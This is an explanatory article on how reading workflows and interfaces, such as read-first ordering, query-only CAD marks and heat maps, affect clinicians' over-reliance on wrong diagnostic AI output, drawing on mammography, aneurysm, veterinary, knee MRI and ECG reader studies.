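# Reading workflows and interfaces that limit the influence of wrong AI output on clinicians

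## How wrong AI output changes a reading, and where design can act

Diagnostic AI systems analyse a medical image or a description of a case and return a finding, a score or a suggested diagnosis. In most current uses, a clinician still makes the decision and is expected to notice when the output is wrong. Experiments in radiology and other fields have found that clinicians often fail to notice, and that wrong output can lead them into errors they would not have made alone. Hospitals and manufacturers can try to limit the damage without altering the AI model by changing the workflow (when the output appears, and for which cases) or the interface (what the output looks like, and whether the clinician has to ask for it).

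The first example is a screening mammogram because much of the evidence comes from breast screening. Radiologists use the term "reader" for the clinician who interprets an image.

### One mammogram, from worklist to report

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women through the German screening programme. A radiographer takes four X-ray images, two of each breast, and two radiologists read them independently. If either finds something suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman, meaning it calls her back for ultrasound, further X-ray views or MRI. (Here "recall" does not mean sensitivity, as it does in machine learning.) Of every 1,000 women in the study, the programme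 recalled about 42, took biopsies from about 10 and diagnosed breast cancer in about 6.

AI output can affect a reading before anyone opens the images. In the German study, the software labelled examinations "normal" in the worklist if it scored them as highly unsuspicious. MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial with 105,934 women, used the AI score to decide how many radiologists would read each examination. Examinations with a score of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those with a 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

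Design can next act when the reader looks at the images. In concurrent reading, the output is visible from the start, usually as outlines around suspicious regions with a score for each. In the Radiological Society of North America's news report *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, Jesse Gommers, who tracked radiologists' eye movements during such readings, says that low scores probably reassured readers and let them move on faster, while high scores prompted a second look. The software can instead hide its marks until the reader queries a location or records a provisional judgement.

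AI output can also appear later, after a reader has made a decision. In the German study, if a reader called an examination unsuspicious but the AI had scored it as highly suspicious, an alert appeared with a suggested location, and the reader accepted or rejected it. In the GEMINI study (*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*), the ordinary readers never saw the AI opinion. Senior readers saw the marked regions only when the AI favoured recall and the human readers had decided against it. A programme may also let the AI replace one of the two readers, so that its opinion counts as a vote.

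Radiologists commonly report the conclusion of a reading as a BI-RADS category. BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System, is the American College of Radiology's standard vocabulary and classification for breast images. Category 0 means an incomplete examination, 1 negative, 2 benign, 3 probably benign, 4 suspicious, 5 highly suggestive of cancer and 6 biopsy-proven cancer. *BI-RADS Classification*, a teaching summary of the fifth edition, puts the risk of cancer below 2% in category 3 and from 2% to 95% in category 4. A single step on this scale can change what happens to a case. In the screening study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a 4 or 5 from either radiologist sent the case to a consensus meeting, but a 3 did not.

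### Four ways to go wrong

Researchers usually measure the effect of AI output in a reader study, in which several clinicians interpret the same cases under different conditions, such as with and without AI. They report sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that the reader calls diseased, and specificity, the share of disease-free cases that the reader calls disease-free. The AI's own errors can be false positives, which mark or name a disease that is not there, or false negatives, which leave disease unmarked or call the case normal.

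Between them, reader and AI can produce four bad outcomes:

- The reader accepts a false-positive output, and a healthy person undergoes a scan or a biopsy for nothing.
- A false-negative output reassures the reader, who then misses disease. Ten mammography readers had a median sensitivity of 39% on cancers that the AI had left unmarked, against 71% unaided, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.
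- The reader has already judged the case correctly, sees a contrary output and gives the judgement up.
- The reader rejects correct advice. A statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, calls the general tendency algorithmic aversion.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* shows that human arbitrators' scepticism of the AI had both good and bad results in a study of 50,000 British women. The arbitrators overruled many recalls that the AI had proposed wrongly, but also some for women whose cancers surfaced later, between screening rounds or at the next one.

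Every design involves a trade-off of this kind. Raising the operating threshold, the score above which the software shows a mark, removes false-positive marks but leaves more disease unmarked. Asking readers to commit to a reading before they see the output protects them from following it blindly, but may leave them attached to a mistaken first view. Teaching readers to ignore the AI also has a drawback, because they would lose the large benefit of correct advice. In one example from Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) in *ESR Essentials*, 4 of 14 radiologists recalled a woman with invasive cancer when they read her mammogram unaided, and 11 of 14 did with AI. In another, 12 recalled a healthy woman unaided and 7 did with AI.

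### What an average conceals

Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases. A reader working alone is right in 72 of those 90 and in 8 of the other 10, for a total of 80. With the AI's output on screen, the same reader is right in 81 of the 90 but only 3 of the 10. The total rises to 84, so a published average would show an improvement, even though the reader is now wrong in 7 of the 10 cases that needed an independent judgement.

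If *e* is the AI's error rate, assisted accuracy is (1 − *e*) × (accuracy when the AI is right) + *e* × (accuracy when it is wrong). When *e* is small, the second term has little effect on the total. In the example, the AI raises accuracy by 10 percentage points when it is right and lowers it by 50 when it is wrong, so average accuracy is higher with the AI than without it as long as the AI errs in fewer than one case in six.

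This is a reason to ask for results split by whether the AI was right, but the averages still matter. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that in the MASAI trial cancer detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women while the screen-reading workload fell by 44%. The rate of interval cancers, those that surface between screening rounds, was no worse than with standard reading. That result limits how large any hidden losses can be, but it doesn't show where they occur.

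### Automation bias and anchoring

Most of these errors come from two mechanisms, which call for different remedies. Automation bias means following an automated suggestion without enough independent checking. Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first judgement one sees, whatever its source. When clinicians see the AI output first, both biases pull them towards it, and an observer can hardly tell which one is responsible.

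When the clinician reads first, the initial judgement is their own, and anchoring makes them less likely to accept the AI's output, whether it is right or wrong. Radiologists knew about anchoring before AI. *Why we still miss breast cancers* describes it as staying fixed on an initial diagnosis despite conflicting information, often because of overreliance on previous reports by the radiologist or a colleague. Putting the human reading first therefore replaces the AI's output with the clinician's own judgement as the anchor, and experiments that vary the order are designed to measure which anchor does more harm.

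Researchers use terms such as "anchoring" and "automation bias" inconsistently. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a simulation by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in which readers revised a correct first read towards wrong AI advice in 61 of 180 readings. The team labelled this "anchoring-related revision", but it looks more like automation bias, because the readers abandoned their first judgement.

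A changed answer is not always a sign of bias. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave their reasons for changing a category after seeing AI output. Some said the AI had drawn their attention to a finding they had overlooked, and others said they trusted the AI more than themselves. Good design would preserve revisions prompted by an overlooked finding and discourage those made because the reader trusts the AI more than their own judgment.

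### The mammography experiment of 2023

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that radiologists follow wrong suggestions they believe come from modern AI. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category that they believed an AI system had produced. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the readers reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. The table gives the mean percentage of mammograms that readers categorized correctly, with its standard deviation.

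| Readers' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 ± 11.7 | 19.8 ± 14.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 ± 10.1 | 24.8 ± 11.6 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 ± 4.2 | 45.5 ± 9.1 |

Even very experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, chose the correct category less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. Inexperienced readers were significantly more likely than either of the other two groups to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category.

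These figures compare two sets of mammograms, both read with a suggestion on screen. They do not show how the same people would have rated the 12 mammograms without a suggestion, and part of the gap may come from harder cases. A wrong category also does not always mean a wrong decision, since women in category 1 or 2 go home without further tests.

### False marks on brain scans

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in artery walls, on 20 MR angiography scans, which show the brain's vessels without surgery. They read each scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial program's marks and once without. Ten of the scans had at least one false-positive mark. The program had made these mistakes in routine practice, and in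 half of them it had marked a harmless loop in a vessel. The researchers first showed the readers five cases with correct marks, then told them to look at the marks before the original images. This set-up encouraged the readers to trust the program.

The three least experienced readers, residents with 6 to 12 months of neuroradiology, changed their readings most. They rated the places the AI had falsely marked "certainly not" an aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without AI and in 7 of 30 with it. Their recommendations for a follow-up MRI at those places rose from 9 to 21. Board-certified radiologists went from 18 "certainly not" ratings to 14, a difference that chance could explain, and the three neuroradiologists gave 19 with and without AI.

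The same residents also gained the most, with sensitivity rising from 69% to 100%. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, although with so few readings the fall was not statistically significant. Across all nine readers, sensitivity rose from 88% to 97%, specificity stayed at 79%, and mean reading time dropped from 179 to 136 seconds. These group figures show the benefits of the AI but not the residents' fall in specificity.

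Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons even when they doubted it. A better display will not solve this problem, because it does not stem from how they perceive the finding. Kim and colleagues did not test false-negative output, and several of their readers showed little concern that the program might miss an aneurysm.

### What planted errors do to the figures

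In the mammography experiment, 30% of the test suggestions were wrong, which Sánchez describes as far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. The rate was deliberately high, because a reader study with realistic error rates would need thousands of cases to collect a handful of AI mistakes. But readers' overall accuracy depends on the share of suggestions that are wrong. Inexperienced readers in the experiment were right on about 62% of the 40 test mammograms. If they behaved the same way with an AI that erred in 5% of cases, they would be right on about 77%.

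Test sets full of cancers and AI errors could understate how readily readers accept a false-negative output in practice. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard researcher quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), points out that people miss more targets as targets become rarer. In the AI group of the German study, radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations that the software tagged as normal, or roughly one in 7,700. That count leaves out any cancers the readers also missed, but it suggests that readers in practice seldom meet a "normal" tag that is plainly wrong, and so have little reason to stay suspicious.

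False-positive output may have the opposite effect and lead radiologists to reject correct advice. Kim and colleagues consider a population in which 2% have an aneurysm and an AI with a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5%. Among 1,000 people, the AI would flag about 18 of the 20 who have an aneurysm and about 162 of the 980 who do not, so only one flag in ten would be true. (Kim and colleagues say one in nine, which is the ratio of true flags to false ones.) In their experiment, by contrast, half the scans carried only true marks. A radiologist who sees nine false flags for every true one may well learn to dismiss them all, and missing the true flags would then be a larger danger than accepting the false ones.

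Simulated advice adds a further uncertainty because experimenters choose where to put the errors. A real system's errors may fall on cases that readers also find hard, or on cases where readers would easily notice them. Study conditions can also change how carefully people read. They may take less care because no patient is at risk, but readers who know they are looking for aneurysms probably search harder than they would on a busy day. These experiments are good evidence that wrong output sways readers, and they allow a fair comparison of two designs under the same errors, but a hospital cannot use them to estimate how many patients the effect will harm each year.

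### The choices, in order

Someone setting up a diagnostic AI system meets the design choices in roughly this order:

1. What the intended use permits, that is, the manufacturer's cleared or certified statement of who may use the device, for what, and at which point in the reading.
2. Which cases, if any, the AI decides alone, and how many readers see the others.
3. Whether the output is visible from the start or only after the reader has recorded a provisional judgement.
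4. Whether marks appear unasked or only when the reader queries a location.
5. What form the output takes: a category, an outline, a heat map, a confidence score.
6. Which results the system withholds because they are weak or uncertain.
7. Whether the AI checks the reader's decision afterwards and raises an alert if it disagrees.
8. What the system records about each reading, and who looks at those records once the device is in daily use.

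## Reading first, then revealing the AI result

In a read-first workflow, the reader records a provisional judgement before seeing the AI result, and may then revise that judgement. Researchers also call this design "two-step" or "human-first", and call concurrent reading "one-step" or "AI-first".

Experiments only partly support the idea that reading a case before seeing the AI result keeps readers from following it blindly. In some studies, readers who commit to an answer first follow wrong output less often, but they also disregard correct output. In one experiment with mammograms, the order made almost no difference.

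### The procedure

A complete read-first workflow has five steps:

1. The reader examines the images and the clinical information while the software hides all its output, including any "normal" label in the worklist.
2. The reader records a provisional judgement, such as a BI-RADS category or a list of findings with their locations, preferably with a level of confidence. The software saves this entry so that later changes cannot overwrite it.
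3. The software reveals its output.
4. The reader compares the two, looks again at the images where they differ, and keeps or revises the judgement.
5. If anything changes, the reader records the reason.

The saved entry makes it possible to see how the AI affected the reading. In concurrent reading, a wrong report that matches a wrong output may be the reader's own mistake or one that the AI caused, and nobody can tell which afterwards. The recorded reason helps explain why the reader changed the answer, which the two answers alone do not show. The ten radiology residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* attributed 79 of their 216 category changes to an overlooked finding and 70 to greater trust in the AI. They chose "other or unclear" for the other 67, so the three-option form left nearly a third of the changes unexplained.

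The reader's first entry also has to record a real judgement. If "no finding" is already selected when the form opens, a reader can reveal the AI output without having decided anything.

### Second-reader CAD

Radiologists used this sequence long before current AI. Computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious places on an image, entered mammography in the late 1990s as a "second reader". Radiologists completed an ordinary reading, switched on the marks, and went back to any marked places they had passed over. By convention, they could add a finding because of a mark but were not supposed to drop one because it was unmarked.

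Second-reader CAD adds a second look after a full reading, so it is unlikely to save time. Concurrent CAD can save time because the reader searches the image only once. However, the reader may search unmarked regions less thoroughly and miss abnormalities that CAD did not mark.

Unlike early CAD, many current systems rate the whole examination, so their output can lower a reader's suspicion as well as raise it. This weakens the case for the old second-reader rule. In the residents' study, 67 of the 79 changes made after the AI reported no findings were downgrades to a less suspicious category. The rule would have prohibited all 67, whether they were right or wrong.

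Computer-aided detection (CAD) did not live up to expectations in mammography, and radiologists usually blame its technical limits. According to AuntMinnieEurope, Filippo Pesapane and colleagues suggest that readers may have contributed by relying too much on the CAD marks or second-guessing correct first reads. AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* describes a later variant that hid the CAD result until the participant had selected a region. This variant helped slightly when targets were rare.

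### The veterinary experiment

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared concurrent and read-first workflows with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist looked at 40 X-rays, each from a different dog, and decided which of 33 findings were present on each. An AI system gave each finding a confidence score and put a red triangle beside those that scored 0.6 or more. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and triangles together with the X-ray. The other eight answered first, clicked a button to reveal the same information, and could then change their answers.

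The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had reported it. They chose many X-rays on which the panel had disagreed, because an AI can sway readers more on difficult images.

Readers in the concurrent group reported 71% of the findings that the AI had flagged, and readers in the read-first group reported 65%. The difference met the researchers' standard for significance, a one-sided test at the 10% level, but would not have met the more common 5% level. The panel judged only 52% of the flags correct, so of every 100 flags, the concurrent group accepted at least 19 false ones and the read-first group at least 13.

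In a second analysis, Fogliato and colleagues examined findings close to the flag threshold. A finding with a score of 0.59 and one with a score of 0.60 have almost the same evidence behind them, but only the second gets a red triangle. If readers report the flagged finding much more often, the triangle itself is probably influencing them. The researchers fitted a curve to the readers' answers and estimated that the jump at the threshold was 24 percentage points in the concurrent group and 11 in the read-first group.

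The raw percentages show the same pattern. Concurrent readers reported 20% of the findings that scored just under the threshold and 48% of those just over it, compared with 25% and 40% in the read-first group. Some of the read-first group's increase is probably unrelated to the flags, because these readers gave nearly all their answers before they saw any. The difference between the two groups' increases is therefore a better guide to the effect of showing flags early.

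The eight readers in the read-first group made 10,560 judgements and changed only 70 of them after seeing the AI result. In 47 cases they added a finding that the AI had flagged, and in 18 they dropped one that it had not flagged. They revised only about 5% of the judgements that had initially conflicted with the AI. Their final answers were therefore almost the same as they would have been without AI, so the experiment is close to a comparison of assisted with unassisted reading.

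The order mattered less for findings that called for immediate care. When the AI flagged one, concurrent readers reported it in 67% of cases and read-first readers in 65%. For other flagged findings, the shares were 76% and 65%. The gap was also larger for findings that radiologists often dispute (73% against 64%) and close to zero for the rest. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the planned ones because Fogliato and colleagues made them after seeing the main results.

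Reading first did not slow the radiologists down. The median time per X-ray was 139 seconds in the read-first group and 152 in the concurrent group, and the averages were 191 and 189. Individual radiologists averaged anywhere from about one minute to more than six, so an experiment of this size could have missed a moderate difference. Read-first radiologists also often spent very little time on the AI output after revealing it, which may be a less welcome reason for the similar times.

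Concurrent readers appear to have engaged more with the AI output. They said they would ask a colleague for a second opinion in 11% of cases where they reported a finding the AI had not flagged, compared with 6% in the read-first group. For critical findings, the shares were 22% and 9%, although some readers never asked for a second opinion. Concurrent readers called the AI useful on 36% of X-rays, compared with 17% for the read-first group. On a seven-point scale for whether the AI made them faster, concurrent readers averaged 4.2 and the read-first group averaged 2.5. The read-first group felt that the AI slowed them down, although measured reading times did not differ.

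The readers had one view of each dog and no clinical history, and they knew no animal's treatment depended on their answers. They used an unfamiliar interface for only two sessions. The gap in perceived usefulness widened from under 10 percentage points on the first five X-rays to about 30 on the last five, so a longer trial might have found a different balance.

### When does concurrent reading come out ahead?

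Fogliato and colleagues also split their results by whether the AI was right. They did this for findings on which radiologists usually agree, where the panel's verdict is most reliable. The table shows the results, with standard errors in brackets.

| | Concurrent | Read-first |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | | |
| Accuracy | 96% (1) | 94% (1) |
| Absent findings wrongly reported | 4% (1) | 6% (1) |
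| Present findings missed | 11% (2) | 8% (2) |
| **AI wrong** | | |
| Accuracy | 62% (2) | 66% (4) |
| Absent findings wrongly reported | 41% (3) | 36% (4) |
| Present findings missed | 27% (4) | 25% (7) |

Concurrent reading was 2 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 4 points less accurate when it was wrong. Which workflow has the higher overall accuracy depends on the AI's error rate, *e*:

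- Concurrent: 96(1 − *e*) + 62*e* = 96 − 34*e*
- Read-first: 94(1 − *e*) + 66*e* = 94 − 28*e*

The two are equal when 6*e* = 2, which means the AI is wrong in one case out of three. Concurrent reading is more accurate overall when the AI is wrong less often than that.

Most diagnostic AI passes that test easily. The system in this experiment was right on 94% of findings. At that rate, over 1,000 findings, concurrent readers would judge about 940 correctly and those who read first about 923. Reading first would add two or three correct judgements among the 60 findings the AI got wrong, but lose about 19 among the 940 it got right.

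The break-even point is very uncertain, because the 2-point difference has a standard error of about 1.4 points and the 4-point difference has one of about 4.5. If both true differences were one standard error less favourable to concurrent reading, they would be 0.6 and 8.5 points, and the break-even point would fall to an error rate of about 7%, close to the AI's actual error rate. If both were one standard error more favourable, concurrent reading would be more accurate at any error rate. The experiment therefore does not show which workflow is more accurate with a good AI.

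Overall accuracy also gives a missed finding and a false alarm equal weight. The published rates imply that, when the AI was right, about 50 of every 1,000 findings assessed were present. At that rate, concurrent readers would raise about 38 false alarms and miss five or six findings, while read-first readers would raise 57 false alarms and miss four. Concurrent reading therefore avoids 19 false alarms but misses one or two more findings.

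Anyone who considers a miss more than about 13 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore prefer reading first, even when the AI is right. The read-first group also did better on both kinds of error when the AI was wrong, so the AI's error rate would not affect that person's choice. A ratio of 13 to 1 is plausible for a missed cancer against an unnecessary extra scan. But the difference in misses is little more than one standard error, so this is a reason to distrust the simple break-even and not enough evidence to favor reading first.

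### Wrong advice before and after the first read

Pesapane's team at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan tested this order with mammograms. According to AuntMinnieEurope, six breast radiologists read 200 examinations in three sessions at least a month apart: without AI, with AI, and with AI plus heat maps. Half of the examinations showed cancer. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one BI-RADS-like category, making them wrong but plausible.

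In the second session, readers followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) when they saw it before making their own decision, and in 61 of 180 (33.9%) when they saw it after a first read. The difference is about 2 percentage points. The readings were not independent, but even if they were, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 8 points in favour of seeing the AI first to 12 points in favour of reading first.

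The team seems to have divided the AI-second rate by all altered cases, whatever the reader had first thought, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. They defined that rate as the inappropriate revision of a *correct* first read, so one would expect it to leave out readings that were wrong from the start. But each rate has a denominator of 180, and together these cover all 360 readings of altered cases (six readers with 60 cases each). The subgroup rates fit the same pattern. The two least experienced readers followed wrong advice in 41.7% of AI-first readings and 38.3% of AI-second readings, or 25 and 23 out of 60. The two most experienced had rates of 30.0% and 28.3%, or 18 and 17 out of 60.

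If so, 33.9% understates how often readers gave up a correct judgement. Readers working alone were right on 86.2% of the unaltered cases. If their first reads of the altered cases were equally accurate, about 155 of the 180 were correct, and readers abandoned 39% of those. The AI-first rate probably overstates how often the AI misled readers, because it counts those who would have chosen the wrong category without any help. A comparison without these biases might therefore show no benefit from reading first, or even a small disadvantage.

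The heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's output, seemed to matter far more than the order. In the session with heat maps, readers followed wrong advice in 32 of 180 AI-first readings (17.8%) and 31 of 180 AI-second readings (17.2%), about half the earlier rates. The least experienced readers improved most, with their rate in AI-first readings falling from 41.7% to 20.0%.

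That session came last, however, after the radiologists had already read the same examinations twice and used the AI on them. A month's gap makes them less likely to remember individual cases, but does not stop them from learning how the system behaves. The effect was also weaker in the adjusted statistical models than in the raw counts. For AI-first readings, the odds ratio was 0.56 in the adjusted models, compared with about 0.38 from the raw counts.

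The heat maps may also have helped readers spot the false categories if the software drew them from its original analysis, because the colours may then have contradicted the altered recommendation. When a system makes a real mistake, its heat map would normally match the mistake and highlight the wrong region.

Pesapane and colleagues conclude that a safer workflow may require readers to read each case unaided first and record their first impression. They also recommend training on common AI failures and on cases where human and AI disagree. Their data do not show that an unaided read protects against wrong advice, because readers who had just completed one were about as likely to follow the AI as those who had not. The argument for keeping a record is stronger, because the correct judgements that readers gave up could be counted only by comparison with their first reads.

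### Knees and electrocardiograms

*Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) found that clinicians were more accurate when they saw the AI's diagnosis from the start (concurrent) than when they read the case first (read-first). Its two experiments used simulated AI advice. In the first, 12 radiologists judged 240 knee MRI scans with an AI that was right 80% of the time. Each radiologist read half the scans concurrently and half read-first, and the AI's diagnosis came with a heat map for half the scans in each condition. In the second, 44 cardiology residents and specialists diagnosed 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs) with an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group worked concurrently and the other read first, and both later saw a written explanation of the AI's diagnosis. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

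| Readers | Unaided | Read-first, AI | Concurrent, AI | Read-first, AI and explanation | Concurrent, AI and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI, less experienced | 77 | 84 | 81 | 73 | 83 |
| Knee MRI, more experienced | 81 | 85 | 85 | 80 | 86 |
| ECG, less experienced | 45 | 63 | 83 | 67 | 82 |
| ECG, more experienced | 66 | 68 | 82 | 69 | 82 |

In both experiments the average for concurrent reading was significantly higher. But in the knee experiment the whole advantage came from the scans with heat maps. Without them, reading first was as good as concurrent reading for the more experienced radiologists, and 3 points better for the others. Reading first and then seeing a heat map left both groups slightly below their unaided accuracy. With only 12 readers, none of the comparisons between single conditions was statistically significant.

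In both of their experiments, Cabitza and colleagues found that explanations made readers who judged the case before seeing the AI result more likely to give up a correct judgement for wrong advice. They argue that an explanation makes the AI more persuasive whether or not the AI is right. This conflicts with the Milan results, in which heat maps appeared to protect readers. Practice might explain the difference between reading with and without heat maps in Milan, but it cannot in Cabitza and colleagues' knee study, which mixed the two kinds of scan in random order.

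The ECG results favour concurrent reading by a much wider margin, 14 to 20 percentage points when the AI gave a diagnosis alone. These results are almost implausibly good. The AI was right on 14 of the 20 ECGs, so a reader who got only those right would score 70%. The less experienced concurrent readers scored 83%, so they must also have correctly diagnosed at least 43% of the ECGs that the AI got wrong. Readers with similar experience scored 45% on all the ECGs without help. The concurrent group must therefore have accepted nearly all the correct diagnoses and hardly been affected by the wrong ones.

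Seeing a diagnosis early may have helped the concurrent group think. Cabitza and colleagues suggest that it may replace the reader's gut reaction and leave more room for deliberate reasoning. Or the concurrent group may have been better at reading ECGs to begin with. The researchers divided the participants at random and considered the groups equal in expertise, but the concurrent group never gave unaided answers, so nobody can check whether they were equal. The groups were also small, with 21 people reading first and 23 reading concurrently.

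In both experiments, Cabitza and colleagues compared the reading orders only by overall accuracy, not separately for cases where the AI was wrong. Their results support concurrent reading as a way to benefit from AI advice, but don't show whether reading first limits the harm from bad advice.

### How firmly readers hold to a first answer

The revision rates in these studies vary widely. The veterinary radiologists almost never changed their minds, while those in Milan moved towards wrong advice in a third of the altered cases. A useful measure of such movement is the "weight of advice". If *I* is a person's initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate, then

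weight of advice = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

A reader who estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if the reader ignores the advice and 1 if the reader adopts it completely. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work on this measure. People typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, although moving halfway is generally reasonable when the advice is sincere and independent of their own view. General practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI moved 54% of the way.

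Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates on screen. The AI's estimate influenced their final answers almost as much as their own earlier one did. About 7% of the time, wrong AI advice overturned a correct assessment. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but the resulting errors were larger. Experts with more experience, and those who had been more confident when working alone, relied on the AI less.

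The pathology study suggests that a first judgement loses some of its influence with time. The pathologists gave nearly equal weight to the AI output and their own estimates from two weeks earlier, whereas the veterinary radiologists almost always kept the answers they had given minutes before. The tasks differ so much, however, that timing is only one possible reason. The pathology study also did not test the effect of order, because nobody saw the AI output immediately after committing to an answer.

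The residents in the BI-RADS study waited four weeks between readings, but then saw their earlier category and confidence score next to the AI output. They changed the category in 9.7% of 2,230 readings. Of those changes, 60.6% were towards the category that two experts had agreed on, and 37.0% were away from it. Their agreement with the experts on which breasts looked suspicious enough for category 4 or 5 rose from 72.0% to 82.3%, with no increase in false alarms. Exact agreement on the category rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%.

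Residents changed their readings much more often when they were less confident in them. They revised 27.0% of the readings they had given a confidence of 2 out of 5, but only 3.6% of those they had rated 5. This is reassuring if their confidence was justified, but otherwise reading first makes confident mistakes hard to correct. In 325 readings, the residents kept their category but changed their confidence, mostly because they trusted the AI. A workflow that records only the category would not capture these changes.

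The study had no group that read the images a second time without AI, so some of the changes may have come from a second look at the mammogram.

### Does reading first throw away good advice?

The main objection to read-first workflows is that readers defend their first answer and so reject correct advice along with wrong advice. They might do this because people look for evidence that confirms what they already think and dislike abandoning a decision they have put effort into. Fogliato and colleagues also cite work in which people regretted reversing a decision even when the reversal led to a better result. Reopening a finished case also interrupts readers, who have to reconstruct what they were thinking.

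The veterinary experiment is good evidence for the objection. The AI was more accurate than the group's members, but they gained little from it because they revised only one disagreement in twenty. The more experienced ECG readers also gained little when they read first, going from 66% to 68%, while their colleagues who saw the AI's diagnosis from the start reached 82%.

The loss is not inevitable. In the knee experiment without heat maps, the less experienced radiologists improved from 77% to 84% when they saw the AI result after committing to an answer, a larger gain than with concurrent reading. The residents also found more of the suspicious breasts, although they had their own first answer in front of them. Readers can evidently accept correct advice after a first judgement, at least when they are unsure of that judgement.

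The lost advice may also matter less than the amount suggests. Among the veterinary radiologists, the order made little difference to critical findings, and most of those who commented said the AI had helped mainly with minor or incidental ones. A reader who ignores such suggestions does little harm and may spare the patient some unnecessary tests. In screening, though, the AI is there to catch what a careful reader overlooks, so habitually dismissing findings that differ from the reader's own would defeat its purpose.

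Designers can try to keep the benefits of concurrent reading while protecting against wrong output. Fogliato and colleagues propose showing readers the AI output from the start, but having them write down their reasons when they disagree with it on a critical finding and the AI is fairly confident. They also suggest getting a second radiologist's opinion in such cases. Both ideas guard against carelessly rejecting good advice, but they don't stop readers from accepting bad advice and might even encourage it, since agreeing would take less work. Asking readers to also record the supporting image evidence when they agree with a serious finding would avoid that incentive, but would take more time.

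Although concurrent reading did better in their experiments, Cabitza and colleagues advise hospitals to have clinicians read first when a new system arrives, and again for short periods at regular intervals. Hospitals can use the saved first answers to measure how well clinicians perform without the AI, whether their skills are declining, and how often the output changes a decision for better or worse. A hospital that alternated this with concurrent reading on comparable cases, and later checked the diagnoses, could work out its own break-even point. This comparison would need many cases, and readers who make a serious first attempt each time instead of clicking through to the result.

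## Showing AI marks only when the reader asks

A read-first workflow hides the AI result until the reader has judged the whole case. Interactive CAD instead shows its marks and scores one location at a time, and only when the reader queries that location. The reader has to notice a suspicious location without help, but gets help deciding whether it is cancer.

In the main reader studies, this design improved detection modestly, and less experienced readers gained most. It hides many false marks, but also correct marks on cancers the reader has overlooked.

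### How a query works

Researchers at Radboud University Nijmegen Medical Centre in the Netherlands developed interactive CAD for breast screening. *An interactive computer aided decision support system for detection of masses* (Karssemeijer, Hupse and colleagues, 2008) reports that four non-radiologists and two radiologists performed significantly better on 60 cases when they used an early workstation. The group later ran two larger studies.

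*Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (Samulski, Hupse and colleagues, 2010) describes a workstation that showed CAD marks only when the reader asked for them. A commercial CAD program analysed each mammogram in advance, and the workstation stored the results without showing them. When the reader clicked on a place the program had marked, the workstation outlined the region and gave a malignancy score, with colours running from yellow for low suspicion to red for high. Clicking on an unmarked place produced no outline. Readers could not display all the marks at once, and they could report any finding regardless of the software's result.

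The researchers set the operating threshold low, so that the software averaged two false marks per image in normal cases. Systems that prompt for masses usually averaged about 0.5. The researchers expected readers to tolerate more false marks if many of them stayed hidden.

### Why the help comes at the judgement

Ordinary CAD prompts are useful when radiologists miss cancers because they don't see them. Nico Karssemeijer, who led the Nijmegen work, told a radiology conference in 2008 that misinterpretation was a much more common cause, according to AuntMinnie. In such cases, a prompt points to a mass that the radiologist has already seen and judged harmless.

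Several findings fit this explanation. Samulski and colleagues cite studies in which readers still missed many cancers that CAD had marked. In *Clinically missed cancer*, Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver (2012) found that radiologists ignored more than two-thirds of the CAD prompts, although ignoring a prompt is often correct because so many are false.

The other part of the theory is that the software is better at assessing suspicious locations than its many false marks suggest. Earlier work had found that CAD performed about as well as experienced readers when they were compared only on locations that radiologists had picked out. Interactive CAD is also limited to locations picked by the reader, who chooses where to click.

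The researchers had also combined the two judgements by formula, without showing readers any marks. If *r* is the reader's score for a finding, *c* is the software's score and *w* is the weight given to the software, then

combined score = (1 − *w*)*r* + *wc*

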